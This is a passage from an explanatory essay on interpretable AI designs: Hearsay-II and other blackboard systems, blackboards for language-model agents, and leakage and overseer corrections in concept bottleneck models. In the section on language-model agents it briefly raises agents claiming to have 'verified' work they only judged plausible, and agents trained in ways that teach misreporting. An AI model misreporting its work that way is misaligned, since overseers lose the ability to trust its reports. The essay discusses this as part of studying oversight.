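Many modules were usually ready to act at once, so a scheduler chose among them. For each possible action, it had a list of the entries that had triggered it and a rough description of what it would add. The scheduler used these, along with the credibility and length of the best existing hypotheses, to calculate each action's priority, and ran the action with the highest priority. A monitor then checked whether the new entries met any other module's condition, and the cycle began again. Erman and colleagues call this opportunistic problem solving,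 because the program worked wherever its evidence was best instead of going through the sentence from left to right.

### One question, from sound to answer

The researchers published a 39-step trace of the program's work on the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say. One module cut the sound into segments and compared each with 98 stored speech sounds. Another proposed syllables, and the word module then posted 90 words. These included four of the six words in the question ("are", "by", "and" and "Feldman"), and the other 86 were wrong.

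Ratings of single words were unreliable, so the next module looked for word sequences that both the sound and the grammar allowed. It posted "are" at the start of the question with a credibility of 97, "and Feldman" at the end with 90, "eight" with 85, and "Shaw and Marvin" with 75.

The grammar allowed 292 words after "are". A checking module compared them with the sound and rejected 277. Of the remaining 15, "Reddy" scored highest, at 85, while the correct word, "any", scored 65. The scheduler switched to the other end of the sentence before extending either word. There, "Feigenbaum" scored 80, the highest of 100 words that could come before "and Feldman". "Feigenbaum" scored lower than "Reddy" but covered much more of the recording, so the scheduler kept working at that end and soon had "by Feigenbaum and Feldman".

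Another module then added "any" to the front of this phrase. Since "any" was also the last word of "are any", the module merged the two phrases into a complete sentence with a credibility of 85. A stopping module discarded several dozen alternatives that were unlikely to beat it. The program spent 11 more steps on the rest, including "are Reddy cited by", before accepting the sentence. It then translated the question into a command to narrow an earlier list of articles to those by the two authors.

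### What people could see and change

Anyone who reads the trace can find where the program nearly went wrong and which later entries put it right, without a probe or lens. But the blackboard did not show everything that affected the answer.

The credibility ratings were on an arbitrary scale, and the program combined them by improvised rules, so a rating of 85 did not mean an 85 percent chance of being right. The scheduler preferred "Feigenbaum" to "Reddy" because of a factor in its priority calculation, and a reader who saw only the two ratings would have expected the opposite choice. The checking module could also bypass the blackboard by directly searching the word module's private list of candidates that had not been posted.

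Most modules also kept private data for their own work, and much of the system's computation happened outside the shared blackboard. The module that built word sequences, for example, used a table of about a million cells showing which of the 1,011 words could follow which. Erman and colleagues report that attempts to move such internal work onto the blackboard either failed completely or slowed the program intolerably.

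The developers could change the program quickly. The first complete version, in January 1976, got more than 90 percent of sentences wrong with a vocabulary of only 250 words. By the end of the year, a very different set of modules got 19 percent wrong with 1,011 words. The researchers attribute this speed partly to the common framework. According to an article in AI Expert, blackboard systems in general share this advantage because developers can add, improve or remove a module without altering the others.

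The developers could also test different strategies, since a trivial change to one module that controlled the search made the program work from left to right. In one comparison, the left-to-right strategy got 53 percent of sentences wrong and the opportunistic one 33 percent. In another, running every module that was ready, in no particular order, raised the error rate from 29 to 48 percent and more than doubled the processing time. But opportunism did harm at the lower levels, where ratings were too poor to guide the search. The correct word ranked between fourth and fifth on average, among about 20 rivals. The developers went back to a fixed order for sounds, syllables and words.

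All these changes were to the program's code, between runs. An overseer may also want to correct an entry while a system is working, but Erman and colleagues report no experiments on this. Their design suggests that such corrections would have worked unevenly. Changing an entry affected every higher entry built on it, so lowering the rating of "Feldman" would have weakened every phrase that contained the name. Deleting an entry might have achieved less. If someone had deleted "any" after the program first proposed it, the program would still have used its grammar to propose "any" as a word that could come before "by Feigenbaum", and the checking module would probably have matched it to the sound and posted it again. The researchers valued this ability to reach the same answer by several routes because it helped the program recover from its own mistakes, but it would also have made a wrong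 answer harder for a person to correct.

### Harpy, the program without a blackboard

Harpy stored nearly all its knowledge in a single network, which its developers built before the system processed any speech. A compiler turned the grammar into a network of words, then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations and adjusted the places where words met. The final network had 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile. Every path from start to end represented a permitted sentence.

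To recognise a sentence, Harpy looked for the path that best matched the recording. It took the segments of sound in order and calculated

score(*n*, *i*) = match(*n*, *i*) + max over *m* of score(*m*, *i* − 1)

where match(*n*, *i*) is how well node *n* fits segment *i*, and *m* is any node that leads to *n*. After each segment, it dropped every path that scored too far below the best one. If the permitted gap were 10 and three paths scored 90, 84 and 71, it would keep the first two. This method, called beam search, keeps many paths when the evidence is unclear and few when one is far ahead. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes.

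Erman and colleagues report the official results from September 1976. The last row of the table shows how many instructions a computer had to carry out for each second of speech.

| | Harpy | Hearsay-II |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,011 words | 1,011 words |
| Test | 184 sentences, five speakers | 22 sentences, one speaker |
| Sentences misunderstood | 5% | 9%; 26% with a harder grammar |
| Computing per second of speech | 28 million instructions | 85 million instructions |

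Harpy was clearly faster than Hearsay-II and probably more accurate. DARPA's goal was an error rate below 10 percent with about 300 million instructions. With the simpler grammar, both programs met both targets, and Harpy needed a third of the computing. The difference in accuracy is less certain, because 9 percent of 22 sentences is only two sentences. *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, by Reddy, reports a worse error rate for Hearsay-II, 16 percent, on about 100 sentences from its training data with the grammar that Harpy used, and says it ran 2 to 20 times slower. *Speech understanding systems* (1977), a summary by the programme's steering committee, gives Harpy's accuracy on whole sentences as 91 percent.

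Erman and colleagues suggest three causes for Harpy's higher accuracy. Its compiled network was so efficient that it could keep pursuing paths with a few badly matched sounds, whereas Hearsay-II had to discard possibilities early and sometimes lost the right one. Harpy also had better rules for how sounds change where words meet, a difference they call an accident of the two projects' histories. Finally, Harpy's developers had debugged and tuned it much more, because they had settled its structure earlier and each test run took less computing. A readable workspace makes faults easier to find, but developers still have to run the program many times.

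Only the difference in efficiency follows directly from the designs. Reddy thought that even the simpler organisation of Hearsay-I, the predecessor of Hearsay-II, would have met DARPA's goals if its developers had known as much about speech sounds as they did by 1977. On that view, knowledge of speech mattered more than architecture.

Both systems in the comparison were readable. Harpy's network consisted of words and speech sounds that people had named, and anyone could read its best path as a sentence. But it had no place for separate modules to exchange hypotheses while it ran. Its speed advantage therefore reflects the time needed to decide at run time which knowledge to use, and is little evidence of how much making a system legible slows it down.

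HWIM, a third program from the DARPA project, also shows that people can understand the messages between modules without a blackboard. Its modules called one another directly and exchanged data in formats specific to each module. Its developers at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman first had people play the parts of modules that had not yet been designed, then replaced those people with programs one by one. People could play these parts because the messages concerned words and phrases.

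Hearsay-II was, however, more flexible than Harpy. Harpy's developers had to express any new kind of knowledge as a change to its network, which also grew very large as the language became more complex. Erman and colleagues concluded that Harpy's design was excellent for a simple, tightly restricted language, but they expected it to have trouble with tasks that needed more varied knowledge.

### Putting control decisions on a blackboard

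Hearsay-II's blackboard showed what the program had concluded about a sentence, but mostly not why it had worked on one part before another. Later designers tried to make decisions about the order of work readable too. Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth built a model of human planning with five blackboards, one of which held decisions about priorities and where to direct effort. Barbara Hayes-Roth then developed BB1, a general-purpose system she described in 1985.

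BB1 has one blackboard for the problem and another for control. Some modules work on the problem, while others post and revise strategies. The scheduler rates possible actions against the current strategies. If progress stalls or time runs short, a control module can post a different strategy, which changes the scheduler's choices.

Hayes-Roth, Johnson and colleagues (1986) write in *Application of the BB1 blackboard control architecture to arrangement-assembly tasks* that a BB1 system can explain its actions in terms of its strategy. Suppose a program that arranges furniture has the strategy "place the largest pieces first" on its control blackboard. If a user asks why it placed the wardrobe before the lamp, the program can cite that entry. The scheduler used the same entry to choose the wardrobe, so the program is citing an actual cause of its choice. Rudin's objection to explaining one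 model with another that imitates it therefore does not apply.

Such an explanation covers only the choice of action. The user would not learn from it how a module worked out where the wardrobe should go, or whether starting with the largest pieces was sensible.

Reasoning about control with explicit strategies takes time, but it can save more time than it uses. *The First Workshop on Blackboard Systems* (Dodhiawala, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1989) reports tests on PROTEAN, a BB1 program that worked out the structure of proteins. The benefits of control reasoning outweighed its overhead, and the program's performance improved. This result doesn't show whether the explanations helped people catch mistakes.

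### Why readable entries were not enough

Corkill, Gallagher and Johnson, who worked on tools for building blackboard systems, call the approach "deceptively difficult" to implement effectively. They cite Nii's observation that the blackboard model does not include a method for designing a system around it. Developers had to choose the levels, the size of each module and how to schedule the work, and they had built most systems from scratch.

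Blackboard systems were often criticized as slow. At the 1987 workshop that Dodhiawala and colleagues describe, participants discussed claims that the systems were too slow for real-time work, for anything beyond prototypes, or for any use at all. Defenders replied that existing systems were fast enough and that better databases, smarter control and parallel computers would make them faster. The participants agreed that the field had no accepted way to measure performance, so neither side could settle the dispute in general.

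Developers also needed help following what their programs were doing. BB1 offered explanations, and Erasmus, a system from Boeing, provided extensive traces and diagnostics after each run. It makes sense that developers wanted such tools, because an ordinary program's code shows which part calls which, but in a blackboard system the order depends on what is on the blackboard at the time. One new entry can trigger several modules and change the priority of many waiting actions, so a person who understood every entry could still be unable to predict what the program would do next.

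This also makes it hard to predict an edit's effect, which Madsen and colleagues require. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer, the effect can be calculated with one multiplication, whereas in Hearsay-II it could depend on a long chain of later scheduling decisions. Dodhiawala and colleagues also note that a program has to work coherently to explain itself satisfactorily. If it jumps between unrelated lines of work, the reasons for its steps are hard to follow, even when each is sound.

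### Blackboards for language-model agents

Researchers have recently returned to blackboards to organise groups of language-model agents. Most such groups give each agent a fixed role and way of cooperating. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) proposes a more flexible design called LbMAS. A control unit based on a language model reads the problem and selects which agents should act. Each selected agent receives the entire blackboard as its prompt and writes its output back to it. The agents communicate only through the blackboard, which also replaces the private memories such agents usually have.

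*ARIADNE* (2026) uses a blackboard in a system that writes programs for coding competitions. The blackboard accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results that all the agents can build on, and it guides a tree search, which explores alternative sequences of decisions. The paper cites earlier work in which posting intermediate results on a blackboard left information less fragmented among agents. As with recent learned workspaces, the blackboard is mainly for coordination, and any benefit to overseers is a by-product.

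LbMAS is stricter than Hearsay-II in one respect. Its agents keep no private memory from one turn to the next, so none of them has a hidden list that another agent can search, as the word module did. A person who reads the blackboard sees everything the agents have told each other.

However, the blackboard keeps the full history and every selected agent reads all of it, so it is not a narrow bottleneck. If each contribution is 500 tokens long, an agent acting after 40 contributions has to read 20,000 tokens, and so does an overseer who wants to see what the agent saw. Hearsay-II recorded which entries had triggered each action, but a language model that reads everything at once leaves no comparable record of which entry influenced its reply.

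The words on the blackboard also have less exact meanings than they did in 1976. When Hearsay-II marked a predicted word as verified, the checking module had found it among the existing candidates or matched its pronunciation to the sound, and anyone could read the code that did so. When a language-model agent writes that it has verified a result, the English is easy to understand, but no programmer has defined what "verified" means. The agent may have run a test, repeated the calculation or merely found the result plausible.

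The old systems had this precision because programmers wrote both the vocabulary and the modules' code. A blackboard alone does not provide it. The modules also had no aims of their own and no training that might have taught them to misreport their work. Blackboard systems are therefore good evidence that readable entries help developers diagnose and rebuild a program, but they provide almost no evidence about catching deliberate misconduct.

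Overseers of language-model agents would have to test what the blackboard entries mean, perhaps by swapping them between problems, as He and Wu did with the messages in small workspace models.

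## Whether concept labels can be trusted and corrected

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts and label the training data with them, but the network learns how to compute each concept and use the result. The meaning of its labels is therefore less certain than that of the entries in Hearsay-II, which programmers fixed in code. When a concept bottleneck model outputs "grey wings: 0.7", an overseer needs to know whether the number describes only the wings and whether correcting it will improve the model's answer.

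### How an accurate concept can carry the answer

Suppose a model has to tell apart four equally common birds, and its only concept is "grey wings". The true concept can narrow the answer to two species at best. But the second part of the model receives a number between 0 and 1, and joint training could settle on these values:

| Bird | Grey wings? | Value passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Gull | Yes | 0.9 |
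| Tern | Yes | 0.7 |
| Blackbird | No | 0.3 |
| Crow | No | 0.1 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept predictions are 100 percent accurate, but the second part can still work out the species from the exact value. A person who reads 0.7 will think the model is fairly confident that the wings are grey, when in this model 0.7 stands for "tern". If that person confirms that the tern's wings are grey and raises the value to 1, the nearest value the model has learned is 0.9, which stands for "gull". The model's answer then changes from right to wrong, even though the correction was accurate.

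Training favours this arrangement. With the negative-logarithm loss, these values add an average of 0.23 to the concept loss, but they avoid a label loss of 0.69 from guessing between two species. The total loss is therefore lower unless the concept loss has at least three times the weight of the label loss. Even then, the model could switch to values such as 0.99 and 0.95 for the two grey-winged birds, which add only 0.03. Giving the concept loss more weight narrows the gaps between the values but doesn't necessarily eliminate them.

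### The first findings

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues attributed the problems they observed to the flexibility of "soft" values like these. They warned that leakage might persist whatever form the concepts took. Even rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it on might not stop it, since enough yes-or-no units can encode a species number. Training the concept units to be uncorrelated did not fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues also saw a use for soft values, since patterns in them might help experts find concepts missing from the list.

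In the same year, Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to see which parts of an image affected each concept. They found that a network could predict a concept accurately without relying only on that concept's features, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) recounts in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Saliency maps are weak evidence by themselves, since most methods for making them failed the randomisation tests.

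*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) provides more direct evidence from artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. A model with soft concepts still predicted the label with high accuracy, which only leakage could explain. With rounded concepts, accuracy fell to about 0.5, as it should have. Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, so the researchers made several predictions with random parts of the network switched off, rounded each one and averaged them. This kept some information about uncertainty while removing the false gain in accuracy. Averaging without rounding seemed to restore the leakage.

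### A loss that limits what each unit carries

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the usual training objective. The layer has few units, but the concept loss only requires that each concept be recoverable from its unit and doesn't limit what else the unit encodes. In the worst case, a unit for wing colour could encode the entire photograph and still satisfy the objective, since the wing colour can be recovered from the photograph.

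Their remedy, the minimal concept bottleneck model, penalises a unit for departing from a target that depends only on the true concept. For a yes-or-no concept the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Leaving out constant factors, the whole loss is

L = L_Y + β L_C + γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the value of unit *j*, tⱼ is its target, and β and γ set the weights. In the four-bird model, the new term would pull gulls and terns towards the same value. The method also adds random noise to each unit, which blurs any small differences that remain.

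To test this, the researchers left some facts about each image off the concept list. They measured how much more the concept units revealed about the missing facts than the true concepts did. In the table, 0 percent means the units revealed nothing extra, and 100 percent means they revealed everything. "Strict" is the minimal model with the highest γ.

| Task | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, concept bottleneck | Leakage, strict | Label accuracy, concept bottleneck | Label accuracy, strict |
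|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two tasks, the listed concepts carry little information about the label. The standard concept models still predicted the label almost perfectly, so they must have used other information that passed through the concept units. Almudévar and colleagues don't count the strict model's low accuracy against it, because a model that used only those concepts should do badly. The strict model still predicted the concepts almost as accurately, at 95.8 percent on birds compared with 96.3.

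The remedy was much less effective on photographs. It barely reduced leakage on CIFAR-10, and the researchers acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely when images vary a great deal. Leakage can also occur when it doesn't help the model. In Shapes3D, the standard model's units reduced uncertainty about an object's orientation by about a fifth, even though orientation had no bearing on the label.

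Leakage affected corrections too. On CIFAR-10 and CUB, the standard model's error could rise as the researchers corrected more concepts. Minimal models with a low or medium γ improved most, especially when some concepts remained uncorrected. On AwA2, where little information leaked, all the models responded about equally well to corrections. One reason standard models can respond worse is that they have no value that means only "present". Researchers usually set a corrected unit to the 95th percentile of its past values, which in the four-bird model would mean "gull". In a minimal model, they can set it to 3, which means only that the concept is present.

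Almudévar and colleagues also object to splitting a concept with several options, such as wing colour, into separate yes-or-no units. In a small experiment with four options, these units often gave near-certain scores to more than one option at once, and they favoured the most common option too much.

### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of why overseers would want to measure leakage before relying on a model. In the example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and its concepts include tumour grade, a rating of how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but no concept covers that, so the model may learn to encode it in the grade. If it did, a doctor's correction to the grade would change the recommendation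 for reasons unrelated to the grade's clinical meaning.

Their two leakage scores use mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits that knowing *a* removes from one's uncertainty about *b*, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about *y*. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the scores as

CTLᵢ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)) / H(y))

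ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, (I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)) / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

where c is a true concept and ĉ the model's prediction of it. CTL, or concepts-task leakage, measures how much more the predicted concept reveals about the label than the true one would. Identifying one of four equally common birds takes 2 bits. The true concept "grey wings" supplies 1 bit and the leaky value supplies both, so the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. ICL, or interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison for what two concepts reveal about each other.

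Parisini and colleagues show both kinds in a task where the label is "yes" if either of two concepts is present. When they gave the concept loss a weight of only 0.01, the model's values for the first concept resembled the label more than the concept. An input that had only the second concept could therefore get a high value for the first. At a weight of 1, the values still showed some of this extra structure. A model with independently trained parts and rounded concept values showed none.

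Besides a weak concept loss and an incomplete list of concepts, they identify two causes of leakage in a model's design. Leakage increases when each concept can carry more information than it needs to, as in concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a list of numbers. It also increases when the final part of the model is too simple for the task. Suppose a bird belongs to a species if it has exactly one of two markings. No weighted sum of the true concept values can express that rule, so joint training can reduce the model's error by distorting the values until a weighted sum works.

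According to Parisini and colleagues, the scores strongly predict how models differ in their response to corrections, much better than earlier measures do. Experiments by Moreau and colleagues are mostly consistent with this. They built a model that classifies illustrated news articles, replaced its final weighted sum with a learned curve for each concept, and added an estimate of concepts-task leakage (CTL) to the training loss. Early in training, the concept "athletic performance" had different typical values for articles on food, music and technology, though it should have been irrelevant to all three. By the end of training, these values were nearly the same. In a separate comparison, the added loss term cut CTL by 73 percent and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points.

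A model trained to lower a score will tend to do well on that score, so correcting the model's concepts is a fairer test. The new model had a leakage score (CTL) of 0.005 and was the only one of four that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. An independently trained model, at 0.027, improved at first and then got slightly worse. The other two had almost equal leakage, at 0.377 and 0.388, but corrections made the first worse and hardly affected the second, whose concept predictions were very inaccurate. The scores also measure only one concept or one pair at a time, so they could miss information that a network spreads over a larger group of concepts.

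### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who earlier led the development of concept embedding models, thinks trying to eliminate leakage makes sense only if the concept list is complete, and real lists rarely are. A classifier without the concept "scales" will have trouble recognising reptiles, however well it predicts its other concepts. If it can use only those concepts, it will be inaccurate, and developers will probably not adopt it.

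Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it keeps such a model accurate and still lets people correct it. The definition divides the representation of each concept into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a remainder Rᵢ. It sets two conditions:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Here X is the input, Y is the label, C is the true concepts, the vertical bar means "given", and −i means every concept except *i*. Sufficiency requires the remainder to contain any information about the label that is in the input but not in the listed concepts. Localisation requires the part that changes when a concept is corrected to contain what that concept contributes to the answer. In the four-bird model, a single number must encode both wing colour and species, so a correction overwrites both.

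Developers can encourage sufficiency by adding a loss L_int, the model's label loss when every listed concept is set to its true value. Localisation is harder to train for directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it tends to follow anyway because networks are biased towards simple solutions. Reading a concept from the place where it is corrected is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

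The main test kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and added 500 unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga counts these units as leakage, but they are strictly a bypass, because they don't carry information under a false label. With a strong L_int, this model identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for an independently trained model that used only the 22 concepts. Its concept predictions were almost as good, scoring 93.7 against 93.9 on a scale where guessing scores 50. Correcting its concepts improved its performance, and after several corrections it did better than the independently trained model with all 22 concepts corrected.

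Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model used to recognise a species. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two models that differed only in their random start. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0. So the model used the named concepts much as a strict model would. But this comparison leaves out the combined effect of the hundreds of smaller weights, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed units had a large effect.

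Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list explains no more and makes many more mistakes. That is a good reason to prefer the leaky model for classifying birds. It is less persuasive if the overseer is looking for something the model should not use, such as a patient's race, because that information could go unnoticed in the unnamed units.

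### Corrections that do harm on the way

L_int trains a model for the case in which someone has corrected every concept, but real overseers will usually correct only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) studies the effects of these partial corrections. The team included Espinosa Zarlenga and Christopher Banerji, one of the researchers behind the CTL and ICL scores.

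The conditions for benign leakage provably do not prevent harm. A model can satisfy localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, yet correcting a concept to its true value can still increase the model's average error by any amount. For example, suppose a bird is a gull exactly when its belly is white, and the model gets the concept "white belly" wrong in one photograph out of ten. An unnamed unit is on in exactly those photographs, and the final part of the model learns to reverse the concept when that unit is on, so the model always answers correctly. If a person corrects the concept, the unnamed unit stays on, so the model reverses the true value and gives a wrong answer. Real networks are unlikely to have a unit that tracks errors so exactly, but they can learn weaker dependencies of the same kind between named and unnamed units.

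For their experiments on birds, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained models that also had unnamed units. Fifty concepts allow about 10¹⁵ combinations of corrections, so they sampled 512 orders in which someone might correct all 50. They counted an order as harmful if at any point the model's average loss was higher than with no corrections.

With L_int, correcting every concept reduced the loss by an average of 0.0019. But 91.2 percent of the correction orders were harmful at some point, and at the worst point the loss was on average 0.0054 above its starting value. The damage was small, but an overseer who stopped partway would often have done better to make no corrections. Harm was more common when the concept list omitted more of what determined the species.

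Their remedy penalises any single correction that makes the label loss worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S + i) − ℓ(S))

where S is a random set of concepts already corrected, *i* is one more, and ℓ is the label loss. This term cannot alter the concept predictions directly. It changes only how the rest of the model responds to them. Adding it to L_int cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4 percent and the worst harm by 92.6 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. The concept predictions were slightly less accurate than in a model trained without either loss.

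The same problem can occur without leakage. Correcting one concept but not a related one can produce a combination that never appeared in training, such as a bird with a crest and no head markings. Madsen and colleagues exclude such combinations with their validity condition, but a person correcting a concept can't easily tell when they have produced one.

### Concepts without human labels

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, so many developers start with a trained network and freeze it. They train a small layer to turn its activations into concept scores, then train a classifier on those scores. The concept labels come from a separate collection of images or from a vision-language model, which matches pictures with text. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that high accuracy in such a model is not evidence that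 its concepts match their names.

Researchers replaced the concepts with random combinations of activations. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random combinations. If activations vary in only *m* independent ways, *m* random combinations are normally enough to recover the originals, just as *m* equations are normally enough to solve for *m* unknowns. The classifier can in effect undo the concept layer and work from the original activations.

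To expose this, the researchers used artificial pictures of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule that gives the right class whenever the concepts are right. Guessing would be correct 2.8 percent of the time.

| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Trained classifier correct | Fixed rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
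| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP, a vision-language model | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another vision model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier was nearly perfect in every row, even where the concepts were mostly useless. Grounding DINO's result also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. Each object lacks most of the possible attributes, so a detector that nearly always reports "absent" will usually be right, and Grounding DINO had trouble detecting attributes that were present. It was at a disadvantage because it was trained on natural photographs and tested on artificial shapes.

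Random labelling errors did little damage because they cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors, such as reporting "boat" whenever there is water, teach the concept layer the wrong concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether labelling errors correlate with the network's activations, although this requires some true labels. When the labels come from a different collection of images, developers can train a classifier to tell those images from the new task's images. The more easily it does so, the less they should trust the concepts. This measure needs no concept labels for the new task, and in the experiments it correlated at above 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

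Claude proposed the concepts for the news classifier built by Moreau and colleagues, and the "true" values were similarity scores from other models. A correction therefore replaced the classifier's value for a concept with another model's. Any systematic error in the labels would have gone undetected, which limits what one can conclude from the experiment.

Editing labelled concepts can nevertheless improve the accuracy of models of this kind. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports raising the values of concepts that were present in each image. Accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and from 76.5 to 83.2 percent on bird images. A control that shuffled the links between labels and units indicated that the gains depended on each label being matched to the right unit. On the bird images, the edits corrected 60.7 percent of the wrong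 answers but made 9.9 percent of the right ones wrong. Because many more answers were right to begin with, that is about one new error for every two corrected. The results also depended on the strength of the edit, and these figures are for a mild one, which gave the best balance.

### Captions as the bottleneck

A bottleneck made of sentences does not need a fixed list of concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) used a frozen vision-language model to write five captions per image for five sets of photographs, and three per image for the much larger ImageNet. A filter replaced the names of classes and broader groups with a phrase such as "the object", and a separate text classifier predicted the class from the captions alone. It correctly identified 76.9 percent of the birds in the standard test. The researchers deleted phrases one at a time and measured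 how far the score for the class fell, to find out which phrases mattered.

Cagliyan and colleagues call the design "leakage-free by construction". Training the classifier cannot change the captions, so it gives the caption writer no incentive to encode the class in its choice of words. That incentive was present in the four-bird model. The wording could still reveal the class, however. The caption writer may recognise a tern and describe it in phrases it rarely uses for gulls, and the classifier could learn to rely on those phrases. Almudévar and colleagues found that networks retain information even when it is not useful to them. One could test for this by having someone reword the captions without changing their meaning, and checking whether accuracy falls.

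In the paper's "human intervention" test, which involved no people, the researchers took images from the 20 classes that the classifier most often got wrong and added the top-ranked phrase for the correct class to every caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points on three sets of images, and on birds it rose from 41.7 to 55.5 percent. This confirms that the text controls the answer. But the researchers had ranked the phrases by their effect on the classifier and chose them knowing the correct class, so the test gives little idea of what an honest correction would achieve. An overseer would also have to fix a false statement wherever it appeared in the five captions, because the model averages its predictions over all of them.

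### When people make the corrections

Most of these experiments replace the model's concept predictions with values from a dataset, as if the person correcting the model never made mistakes. A real person helps only on concepts they judge more accurately than the model. In the bird models built by Koh and colleagues, about 3 percent of concept predictions were wrong, or three to four of the 112 for each bird. Someone who replaced all 112 with their own judgments and was wrong 5 percent of the time would make between five and six errors per bird.

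*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies that tested concept models with 705 people. In the first, 363 people each judged ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent with help from a model. It used six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and the researchers chose the emails so that the model was right about eight.

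| Help from the model | Emails judged correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| Its answer only | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could edit | 83% |

People did better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the differences among the three were too small to rule out chance. When the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer judged 55 percent of the emails correctly, while people who also saw its concepts judged 68 percent correctly. Reading the concepts seems to have helped people notice wrong answers, though being able to edit the concepts did not improve overall accuracy.

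People mostly edited concepts that the model had got wrong, as the designers of such models intend. In the second study, 342 people had to tell two species of sparrow apart, an unfamiliar task with more clear-cut concepts. Bogani and colleagues conclude from both studies that concept models, and editing in particular, can make people more accurate than seeing only the model's answer does. But this happened only when the task seemed hard, the concepts were easy to recognise, and people actively used the controls. The researchers also found signs that wrong concept readings reduced people's trust in the model.

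People also edit concepts for reasons other than correcting them. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports that only about half of experts' edits corrected errors, while the rest adjusted concepts that were not wrong. Among lay people using an accurate model, nearly three-quarters of edits changed whether a concept was present, mainly to explore how the model behaved. Participants edited less often over time, and the researchers think they had by then formed an idea of how the model worked. The experts said they gave the model's predictions little weight.

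Leakage can mislead people who explore a model in this way even if they never correct an error. Someone who raised "grey wings" from 0.7 to 1 in the four-bird model and saw "tern" change to "gull" would reasonably conclude that the model had learned that gulls have greyer wings than terns. The change actually came from a code unrelated to how grey the wings are.

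## Whether a concept bottleneck works in a large language model

The bird classifiers had to choose among 200 species, and 112 concepts covered most of what they needed. A language model may have to continue a recipe, a proof or a love letter, and nobody can list beforehand every idea that might affect its next word. Steerling-8B has a very long list of named concepts and an unnamed channel for the rest, so whether its bottleneck works depends largely on how much each contributes to its predictions.

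### Earlier designs

Some earlier language models also had readable parts built in. CB-LLM classified texts using concepts that ChatGPT generated for each dataset, such as "sport" and "business" for news articles. A version that can write text and chat also has a channel whose contents are not named. Gao and colleagues describe how its developers used adversarial training to remove information about the named concepts from that channel. In such training, one network is typically trained to detect the concepts, and another is trained to prevent that detection.

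Codebook features replace a model's activations with a combination of a few entries from a learned codebook. They need no labelled data, but people have to work out afterwards what each entry means. Backpack language models give every word several "sense vectors" that stay the same in all contexts. They predict the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors. A person can study or edit a sense vector, but an ordinary network still computes the weights. These models were much smaller than Steerling-8B, and the tests of codebook features covered only a few tasks.

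### How Atlas labelled the text

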